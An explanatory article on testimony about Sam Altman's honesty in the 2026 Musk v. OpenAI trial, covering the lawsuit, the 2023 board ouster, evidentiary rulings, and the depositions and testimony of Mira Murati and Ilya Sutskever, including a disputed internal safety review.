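# The testimony about Sam Altman's honesty in Musk v. OpenAI (2026)

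## The lawsuit, the 2023 ouster and the witnesses

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of betraying the charity that Musk had helped to found and fund. A federal court in Oakland, California, tried the case in April and May 2026. Much of the evidence concerned Altman's honesty. Former executives and directors of OpenAI testified that he had lied to or misled them, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed their accounts. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed, so no court decided whether the accusations were true.

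### OpenAI's structure

Musk, Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. They wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The founding documents committed the organization to public benefit and ruled out private gain. These facts were undisputed by the time of the trial and appear in the judge's ruling of 15 January 2026, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

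The same ruling puts Musk's donations at about $38 million, the figure most trial coverage used. That total includes quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. Some filings give $44 million. OpenAI's own count was about $45 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026).

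By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. After a fight over who would control a for-profit arm, Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced the for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn returns up to a limit of more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in what remained above that. OpenAI then moved all its employees and substantially all of the intellectual property it had developed out of the nonprofit and into the new company.

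Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In return it received a share of OpenAI's profits and a license to sell products built on its technology. Musk's lawyers treated the 2023 deal as the decisive breach.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits for shareholders but must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of it and Microsoft 27 percent. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that the restructuring also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave it rights to technology developed after OpenAI reaches AGI, which the original agreements had withheld. OpenAI responded at trial by pointing to the size of the resulting charity. One of its lawyers put the nonprofit's stake at $200 billion,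 according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### The ouster of November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board still had the power to dismiss the chief executive. Its six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, and three independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI. The independent directors were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

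At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct (the "Sutskever memo"). It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." The four directors other than Altman and Brockman relied partly on the memo when they voted 4–0 to remove Altman.

They told Altman in a video call on Friday 17 November. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly took over as interim chief executive, and Brockman chose to leave with Altman. Over the following days hundreds of employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. Sutskever changed sides and voted for Altman's return. Altman had made a new board one of his conditions for coming back. On Tuesday 21 November he became chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats.

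The two sides never agreed on why the board fired Altman. Toner testified that the reasons included a lack of "honesty and candor" and resistance to board oversight (Local News Matters, 2026). On the stand, Altman refused to accept that the directors had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

### The claims, the parties and the money

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that suit and filed in federal court in August 2024. The defendants were Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's legal entities and Microsoft. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. Gonzalez Rogers split the litigation, leaving antitrust and other business claims, along with OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk, for a later stage.

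On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that this left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk said he wanted to streamline the case and focus on OpenAI's charitable mission. To prove fraud, he would have had to show that a defendant knowingly made a false statement to him, whereas neither remaining claim required the jury to find that anyone had lied.

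Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by using assets given for a charitable purpose for something else. Such a trust exists only if the donor meant to create one, handed over property and specified a charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk had made ordinary gifts for its general purposes, which create no trust. Musk replied that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, free for others to use and modify. In January the judge found enough evidence on both sides to send the question to trial.

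The second claim was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness one must give up. Musk based it on an implied agreement with OpenAI. The judge applied a two-year deadline for suing (the statute of limitations), which began when Musk discovered the misconduct or had reason to know of it. Musk said that was in 2023, while OpenAI said he had known enough years earlier.

In a separate claim, Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. To prove it, he had to show that Microsoft knew, rather than vaguely suspected, that OpenAI was violating its duties.

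Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial into two phases, liability first and remedies second. The nine jurors sat only for the liability phase, as an advisory jury whose verdict would guide the judge but not bind her. She alone would decide the remedies. Musk wanted her to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organization. He also wanted disgorgement, an order that defendants hand over gains from wrongdoing, and asked that the money go to OpenAI's charity rather than to him.

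Press reports differ on the most the defendants might have to hand over. Mekelburg and Burnson gave $134 billion, and Local News Matters still used that figure on the last day of testimony. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) gave $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, gave $180 billion.

Part of the spread may come from how Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, built his estimate. He attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, or as much as $109.43 billion. Adding Microsoft's gains, which he also calculated, brings the total closer to $134 billion. An estimate based on a percentage of OpenAI's value also rises with the company's valuation, which could account for the larger numbers. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* described the $150 billion as compensatory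 and punitive damages, but Musk had given up compensatory damages before trial, and the judge had ruled that punitive damages were therefore unavailable.

Musk had a business interest in the case. In 2023 he co-founded xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, and in February 2025 he made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The company refused. If he had won at trial, OpenAI would have lost its two top executives and possibly its corporate structure. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt stressed Musk's motives from the start, telling jurors they were there because Musk "didn't get his way with OpenAI," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

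### Why Altman's honesty was relevant

Altman's truthfulness mattered in the lawsuit partly because the board was the main safeguard on the charity's assets, and that safeguard was not working if he misled the directors. A nonprofit has no owners who can sell their shares or vote out the management, so its board has to keep it to its mission. The board also chooses and evaluates the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's expert on nonprofits, told the jury that directors cannot accept a chief executive who fails to give them complete and reliable information. McCauley said that OpenAI's structure worked only if the leadership kept the board informed.

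The jury also had to decide whom to believe. Altman testified that neither he nor the other founders had promised Musk to stay away from a for-profit subsidiary. Yet when Musk threatened to stop funding the organization in September 2017, Altman wrote back that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The jury had to judge what he meant by this and whether Musk had reason to rely on it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Musk said he had stopped giving money because of the same deceptive conduct that the board noticed in 2023, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

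That link is weaker than it sounds, because a chief executive can mislead his directors about product safety in 2023 without having promised a donor anything in 2017. The directors' testimony was direct evidence about how well the board could supervise Altman, but it could do little more to settle the terms of Musk's gifts than make Altman a less believable witness.

### What the judge allowed and excluded

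Gonzalez Rogers ruled on much of the evidence before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March. Several of her rulings applied the rule against hearsay, which generally bars a party from using statements made outside court to prove that what they assert is true. The rule exists because nobody can question the person who made the statement.

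One ruling kept Altman from using the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of his dismissal in his defense. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but defense witnesses could not tell the jury that OpenAI had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm. The judge also saw no basis for admitting the press release with the results. She reasoned that OpenAI could not use the inquiry to strengthen its position without a second trial about the inquiry itself. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and neither had objected. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had negotiated with them, but not what they decided.

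Other rulings went against Musk. The judge excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about the ouster, along with the parts of McCauley's questioning that quoted it. She also excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left. But she let lawyers use Toner and McCauley's testimony about an article the two had written for *The Economist*. The jury therefore heard from people who had dealt with Altman directly, and much less of what journalists and investigators had concluded about the same events.

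The defendants could attack Musk's credibility too. The judge called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" and allowed evidence about it, though not a detailed inquiry into xAI's business. She also allowed evidence of his relationship with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with him, because it bore on Zilis's credibility and her role in passing information between Musk and OpenAI. The judge barred questions about whether Musk used ketamine because the defendants could point to no other evidence that he had.

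The judge limited the testimony of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Musk's expert on AI safety. He could testify that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks without further work on controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks might become catastrophic, an opinion that drew on other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction.

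These rulings were not final. Raising an excluded subject could reopen it, and lawyers could ask to use excluded material to contradict a witness.

### Recorded and live testimony

The jury saw some of the most damaging witnesses against Altman only in video excerpts from depositions, which are sworn questioning sessions held before trial. Witnesses take the same oath as in court, and lawyers for the other side can attend and ask questions. But lawyers select the excerpts, and they had a reason to keep them short because Gonzalez Rogers gave each party a fixed number of hours and had court staff track the time each used. Recorded witnesses also could not respond to anything that came out after their depositions.

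In live testimony, the side that calls a witness asks questions first, and the opposing side then cross-examines. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy cross-examined Zilis, she repeatedly read from Zilis's earlier deposition to show where she thought the answers had changed. The judge could also ask questions, and she asked Sutskever whether OpenAI's technology could have become powerful without substantial capital. Jurors can watch a witness's manner both live and on video, and The Mendocino Voice described McCauley as nervous and at times halting on video. Lawyers on both sides also showed witnesses exhibits (documents and messages admitted as evidence), some of them written years before the testimony.

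The table lists the main witnesses. For Murati and Sutskever, the last column gives the side that cited their testimony against Altman.

| Witness | Role | Date in 2026 | Form | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Plaintiff, OpenAI co-founder | 28–30 April | Live | Musk |
| Stuart Russell | Expert on AI safety | Early May | Live | Musk |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI president | Early May | Live | Defendant |
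| Mira Murati | Former chief technology officer | Early May | Recorded | Musk (cited) |
| Shivon Zilis | Former director, Musk associate | 6 May | Live | Musk |
| Helen Toner | Former independent director | 6–7 May | Recorded | Musk |
| Rosie Campbell | Former OpenAI safety employee | 7 May | Live | Musk |
| Tasha McCauley | Former independent director | 7 May | Recorded | Musk |
| David Schizer | Expert on nonprofit governance | 7 May | Live | Musk |
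| Satya Nadella | Microsoft chief executive | 11 May | Live | Microsoft |
| Ilya Sutskever | Former chief scientist and director | 11 May | Live | Musk (cited) |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of OpenAI's board | 11–12 May | Live | OpenAI |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI chief executive | 12 May | Live | OpenAI |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI "chief futurist" | 13 May | Live | OpenAI |
| Daniel Hemel, John Coates | Experts answering Schizer | 13 May | Live | OpenAI |

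## Mira Murati's recorded deposition

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until she left in 2024. She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a competing AI company. She did not appear in court, but on 6 May 2026 the jury watched video excerpts from a deposition she had given in 2025. Parts of the transcript were already public because the court had unsealed thousands of pages of evidence early in 2026, as Heath (2026) reported in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

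Murati testified that Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review and had undermined her and other executives. She also said that her complaints were about management, and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive when the board fired him.

### The disputed safety review

OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. Murati testified that, as the company prepared to release a new model, Altman told her its legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the board.

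Murati checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she described a "misalignment" between the two men and said she had confirmed that their statements "were not the same thing." When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No." To be safe, she had made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board anyway.

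By Murati's account, the review took place. She accused Altman of giving her a false reason to skip it, not of releasing an unreviewed model.

Murati knew first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her and what she did next. She did not claim to have heard anything Altman and Kwon said to each other, and a finding that Altman lied would depend on that. Altman may have made up the legal department's decision, misunderstood Kwon, or taken a remark about a narrower point as general clearance. Peters reported the testimony as an accusation of lying, which goes further than her answer, since a person can say something false without knowing it. Newsday reported that Altman later told the jury he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

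*The New Yorker* had described the same episode in April 2026, in an investigation of Altman that drew on the Sutskever memo. According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman played down the need for safety approvals when talking to Murati and cited the general counsel. When Murati asked the general counsel, Kwon, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression." The lower-case "sam" suggests a typed message. If Kwon wrote those words, they support Murati's memory of what he told her. Altman could still have made an honest mistake, because a lawyer whose advice had been misheard might well have written the same thing.

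However, the memo does not independently confirm Murati's deposition. By some accounts, she had given Sutskever screenshots and other material, so both may rest on the same exchange.

### Which model it was

The press accounts of Murati's video do not quote her naming the model. Peters called it one of OpenAI's GPT models. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits *The New Yorker* with identifying it as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

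The lawyers in the case also called the model GPT-4 Turbo. In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer asked whether one reason for firing Altman was that he had falsely claimed the legal department told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety board review. McCauley said yes, and added that the directors had seen "screenshots to that effect." These details closely match Murati's story, so the model she described was probably GPT-4 Turbo.

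The day after the video was played, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice reported. Murati's testimony fits the assumption about the false statement but contradicts the one about the release, because she said that she had sent the model to the safety board. Schizer's opinion therefore rested partly on a claim disputed by a witness whose testimony Musk's side had just shown the jury.

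Molo may have conflated two incidents. McCauley's list of reasons for the firing also included a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without safety board review and that Altman had not disclosed to the directors. Murati's "No" was about GPT-4 Turbo, not the India test.

### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

The trial coverage gives few details about the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed individual features as well as whole models. Another item on McCauley's list was Altman's assurance that the board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for documentation of the approvals and found that the most controversial features had not been approved, according to *The New Yorker*'s reporting as relayed by IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

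The India incident indicates that OpenAI was supposed to get approval even for a limited test. The lawyer who asked McCauley about it called the reviewing body the "joint safety board."

The reviews seem to have been fairly informal at first. In a live blog of the trial, Lopatto (2026) noted a witness's remark that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The witness was apparently Toner, whose video the jury also watched that day.

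According to Murati's testimony, people inside OpenAI could disagree about whether a model needed review at all. If she had accepted what Altman told her, the model might have skipped the board because of legal advice that, as she understood it, the lawyers had not given. The review went ahead because Murati, a senior executive, checked with the general counsel and had the authority to send the model through review. A more junior employee might have found it harder to do either.

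By May 2024, OpenAI had described a Safety Advisory Group that reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and made recommendations before release. US lawmakers Warren and Trahan cited that description in a letter to Altman.

### Her wider complaints

Most of what the press quoted from the video concerned Altman's treatment of his executives. Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." Business Insider, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, has "a completely different thing" instead of "completely the opposite." Small differences are to be expected because reporters were transcribing the video as it played, but this one affects the meaning a little, since a manager can tell two people different things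 without contradicting himself.

Business Insider also reported that she said Altman had trouble "making decisions on big controversial things" and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. He could have done this to avoid confrontation as easily as to deceive. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described Murati and Sutskever as having complained about a "conflict-averse management style." That is a milder accusation than the "pattern of lying" in Sutskever's memo, though the effect on the people Altman dealt with may be much the same, because they cannot rely on what they are told.

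Murati gave her most direct answers about Altman's honesty in response to short questions from a lawyer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reproduced them from a post by the reporter Mike Isaac. Asked whether by the fall of 2023 she had perceived Altman as not being candid with her, or truthful or honest, Murati paused for a long time and said, "not always." She said yes when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer, and again when asked whether he had pitted other executives against one another.

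In those exchanges, Murati agreed to the lawyer's wording, which closely follows a sentence in the Sutskever memo accusing Altman of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Since Murati was reportedly one of Sutskever's sources, her agreement shows that she stood by the complaint but does not independently corroborate it. She could, however, speak firsthand about whether Altman had undermined her own role.

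Murati testified that the problems continued after Altman's return. According to a Forbes report cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, he kept delaying important decisions and giving colleagues inconsistent messages. She left OpenAI about ten months after he was reinstated.

News organizations disagree about whom Murati accused of "creating chaos." Bensinger and Babu reported on the day of the video that she meant Altman. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that she had recalled Musk creating chaos among top executives. Bloomberg's version is almost certainly a mistake, because Business Insider quoted her as saying "it is about Sam creating chaos," and Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, years before the events she was describing. Bloomberg may have confused the names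 because witnesses that week criticized both men's leadership, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported.

### The document of September 2022

Murati had put similar complaints in writing more than a year before the ouster. A trial exhibit dated 30 September 2022 shows her list of problems with Altman's management. She apparently shared it with him directly. Field (2026) gives the fullest account in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

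Murati wrote that constant panic about projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn." She wrote that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast, because of constant pressure to change priorities and move people between projects. She also wrote that Altman and the executive team were not aligned on the applied AI team's importance. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, since hearing about them from others undermined the company's leadership.

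In a passage similar to her later testimony about contradictory statements, Murati wrote that Altman often told her two things at once that seemed to conflict. He would say that OpenAI was moving too slowly, or that some person or area was failing, but also that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. When he was unsure, she wanted him to "get informed" by asking her for detailed reviews until he understood the situation. She also wanted him to propose changes through official channels.

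She also objected to how OpenAI was pursuing revenue. The goal people cited most was $100 million, and she said Altman's position was that it did not matter how they got there. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quoted, Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. Musk could cite this as evidence of commercial pressure on the charity, but Murati was objecting in that passage as a product executive, complaining that doing what users wanted was "not in the DNA of OpenAI."

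The document is good evidence that Murati did not invent her criticisms for the trial, because she wrote it before Altman's firing, before Musk sued and before she had a company of her own to promote. In the video she said she still stood by them. But the passages Field quotes describe a disorganized and poorly informed manager, and none of them accuses Altman of lying.

The document also cannot confirm the safety review episode. *The New Yorker* reportedly dated Murati's memos to Altman and the board to soon after that episode. If the model in that episode was GPT-4 Turbo, the 2022 document must predate those memos, because OpenAI did not release even the original GPT-4 until March 2023.

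### Management, safety and Altman's return

Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and resisted the idea that it was about safety. She said she had a very hard job in a complex organization and had been asking Altman to lead with clarity and not to undermine her ability to do it.

That answer makes her testimony less useful to Musk's side, because Murati, the witness closest to the GPT-4 Turbo episode, did not say that Altman disregarded safety. Molo presented the episode as a failure of OpenAI's safety mission, while Murati seems to have seen it as one more case of Altman telling her something that did not match what a colleague said. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a manager whose word is unreliable on most subjects will sometimes be unreliable on safety.

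Murati also said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of why they had removed him, Bensinger and Babu reported. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she was worried about it "completely blowing up." Her messages from those days show her working toward his return.

Murati fought to bring Altman back, and the reason she gave was the company's survival. She did not say that she had come to trust him or that the directors had been wrong about his conduct. OpenAI could fairly argue that she would not have fought for his return if she had thought him a danger to the mission. Toner thought Murati had not owned up to her part in the firing, and testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to it.

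Murati has since repeated both parts of her position. She told *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that she had shared what she was seeing with the board and stood by it. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in June, after the verdict, she said at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back.

### A competitor under oath

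Murati headed a rival AI company and stood to gain if the trial damaged OpenAI or Altman. But she volunteered that she had wanted him to keep his job and declined to call her concerns a matter of safety, which a witness out to hurt him would be unlikely to do. The 2022 document also shows that she held much the same view of his management when she was still one of his senior executives.

The oath supports some of her answers more than others. She risked a perjury charge if she made up the conversation with Kwon, who could have contradicted her. An answer such as "not always" is a judgment about another person's candor and would be very hard to prove false.

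Musk's side used excerpts from Murati's deposition to attack Altman's honesty, but OpenAI also used excerpts to help justify the for-profit business that Musk was suing over. At the end of its case, OpenAI played recorded testimony from Murati and McCauley to show that the company's leaders believed they needed huge outside investment to pay for computing power, The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

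## Ilya Sutskever's memo and his change of side

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, passed many of Murati's complaints to the independent directors in a memo. The directors relied on the memo when they fired Altman, but within days Sutskever was supporting Altman's return. He left OpenAI in 2024 and started a competing company, Safe Superintelligence.

Lawyers questioned Sutskever at a deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, and long excerpts are public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. On 11 May 2026 he testified at the trial for about an hour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Most of what is known about the memo's sources comes from the deposition. His remarks about Musk's donations and the value of his own shares come from the trial.

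### How the memo came about

At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever how long he had been considering removing Altman. He answered, "At least a year." He would not call it planning, because removing Altman had not been feasible earlier. He had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

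Sutskever gave the jury the same estimate of at least a year and said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time," according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Reuters' report that he spent about a year gathering evidence is probably a misunderstanding. In the deposition, he said he collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them, and Bloomberg reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

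The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review cannot be what first made Sutskever want Altman gone, because a year before the ouster, in November 2022, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4. He had doubts about Altman much earlier. In a September 2017 email listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, he and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to "fully trust your judgements" during negotiations over OpenAI's future, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

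Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns, according to Robertson and Lopatto in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Sutskever said in the deposition that the independent directors asked for the memo. The two accounts are consistent, because he also said he had already told the directors his view of Altman when they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from Adam D'Angelo, but could not remember the exact words.

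On the first page of the 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. At the deposition, Sutskever told Musk's lawyer Steven Molo that this had been his view at the time. Asked what action he had thought appropriate, he said, "Termination." At the trial he confirmed that he had written the accusation, Fortune (2026) reported.

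Sutskever connected Altman's conduct to safety more directly than Murati, who had described many of the same problems as purely a matter of management. Sutskever also accused Altman in the memo of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence," according to Piedmont Exedra. He told the jury that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help a company reach "any grand goal," WIRED reported.

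Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear." As a result, he did not ask Altman for his side while preparing the accusations.

Sutskever also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board. Musk's lawyers did not have a copy at the deposition. Molo said they would ask the court for it. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Musk's side had long known about the memo and had never requested it.

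### What Sutskever knew first-hand

Eddy asked in the deposition where the memo's claims had come from, and Sutskever usually named Murati. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from her and that he had probably shown her the finished memo. He had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it.

The table sets out the episodes Eddy asked about and Sutskever's answers.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he said about checking it |
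|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on the safety review | Murati and her screenshots | He did not speak to Kwon |
| The startup accelerator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, who was relaying a conversation with the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap | He did not speak to Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
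| Altman set Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive, against Murati | Murati | He described no check |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | At least partly Murati's screenshots | He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| Altman would neither accept nor reject demands from Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI | Eddy did not ask | He did not know the demands precisely |
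| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run | At least partly his own dealings with Altman | Eddy did not ask |

When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

The screenshots gave the memo evidence beyond rumor. But Murati had supplied most of the material, so both she and Sutskever had chosen what the directors saw. If she left out messages favorable to Altman, Sutskever would have had no easy way to know.

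Sutskever had not investigated the safety review. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, as Murati said it had, or whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. He said he had once thought he knew Altman's position, but realized in hindsight that his knowledge was secondhand.

Sutskever conceded this about his method but did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He said he had instead learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." He called secondhand knowledge useful, but "an invitation for further investigation."

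In the memo, Sutskever had recommended that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and had listed Peter Welinder as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew or Ryder, and he knew of nobody on the board who had spoken to Welinder. He also recalled no discussion with the other directors about contacting the people he had named. These gaps make the memo weak evidence for the episodes that Sutskever had not witnessed, but they do not settle whether the independent directors were right to fire Altman, because those directors had their own reasons for the vote.

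The best first-hand evidence in these excerpts is the episode involving Jakub. Sutskever knew first-hand what Altman had told him, but he must have learned from somebody else what Altman told Jakub. Eddy asked whether Sutskever had perceived the conflicting statements as lying. Agnolucci objected, the lawyers argued, and Eddy moved on without an answer. The episode still gives some independent support to Murati's complaint that Altman told different people different things.

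Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the demands were unfair and blamed Altman for not rejecting them outright. The memo included this complaint, which is about indecision, under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other."

Reuters, WIRED and CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* mentioned none of these concessions in their coverage of his live testimony. The jury may therefore have heard the accusation that Altman lied without hearing how much of the memo Sutskever had taken on trust.

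### Why he voted to bring Altman back

Sutskever misjudged how the staff would react to the firing. He said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to Reuters, he told the jury that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and did not know at first about Microsoft's job offers.

He then signed a letter calling for Altman's return and, as a director, voted for it. He gave the same reason both times he testified. At the deposition, in a passage that Heath quoted, he said he withdrew his support for the firing because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." At the trial he said, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed."

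Sutskever also used the phrase "Hail Mary," an American football term for a desperate last attempt, but reports differ on what he was describing. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, applied it to the decision to remove Altman. Piedmont Exedra reported that Sutskever said it when a lawyer asked why he had reversed himself. The second version is more likely, since it includes the question and fits his explanation that he was trying to save the company.

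Sutskever also disagreed with Toner because he feared OpenAI's collapse. He recalled a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever's own answer at that point was "definitely 'No,'" though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her.

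Like Murati, Sutskever gave the company's survival as his reason for changing sides. He could have done so without changing his mind about Altman's honesty, so his reversal is better evidence of the pressure on the board than of whether the memo was accurate.

Sutskever did criticize how the directors had handled Altman's removal. In the deposition he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters." At the trial he added that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good," WIRED reported. He was a director himself and had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, so he was partly responsible for the haste.

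By the time of his 2025 deposition, Sutskever seemed resigned about what kind of person would end up in charge of AGI. He expected that person to be very good at handling power and compared the choice to one between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for someone "who would be described as a saint" to get there. He was speaking about AI leaders in general, but his remarks suggest that he did not expect a much more trustworthy replacement for Altman.

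### The proposed merger with Anthropic

While Altman was out, OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival AI company led by Dario Amodei. Sutskever said in his deposition that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership under the proposal. He believed the proposal came up on Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, but allowed that it might have been Sunday.

Toner told the other directors about it on a call, and they then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. He remembered that Anthropic's side was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, which ended the talks very quickly. He did not know what the obstacles were.

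Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive." He recalled Toner as the most supportive. On the witness stand he confirmed the talks and said, more mildly, that he was "not excited" about a merger, Reuters reported.

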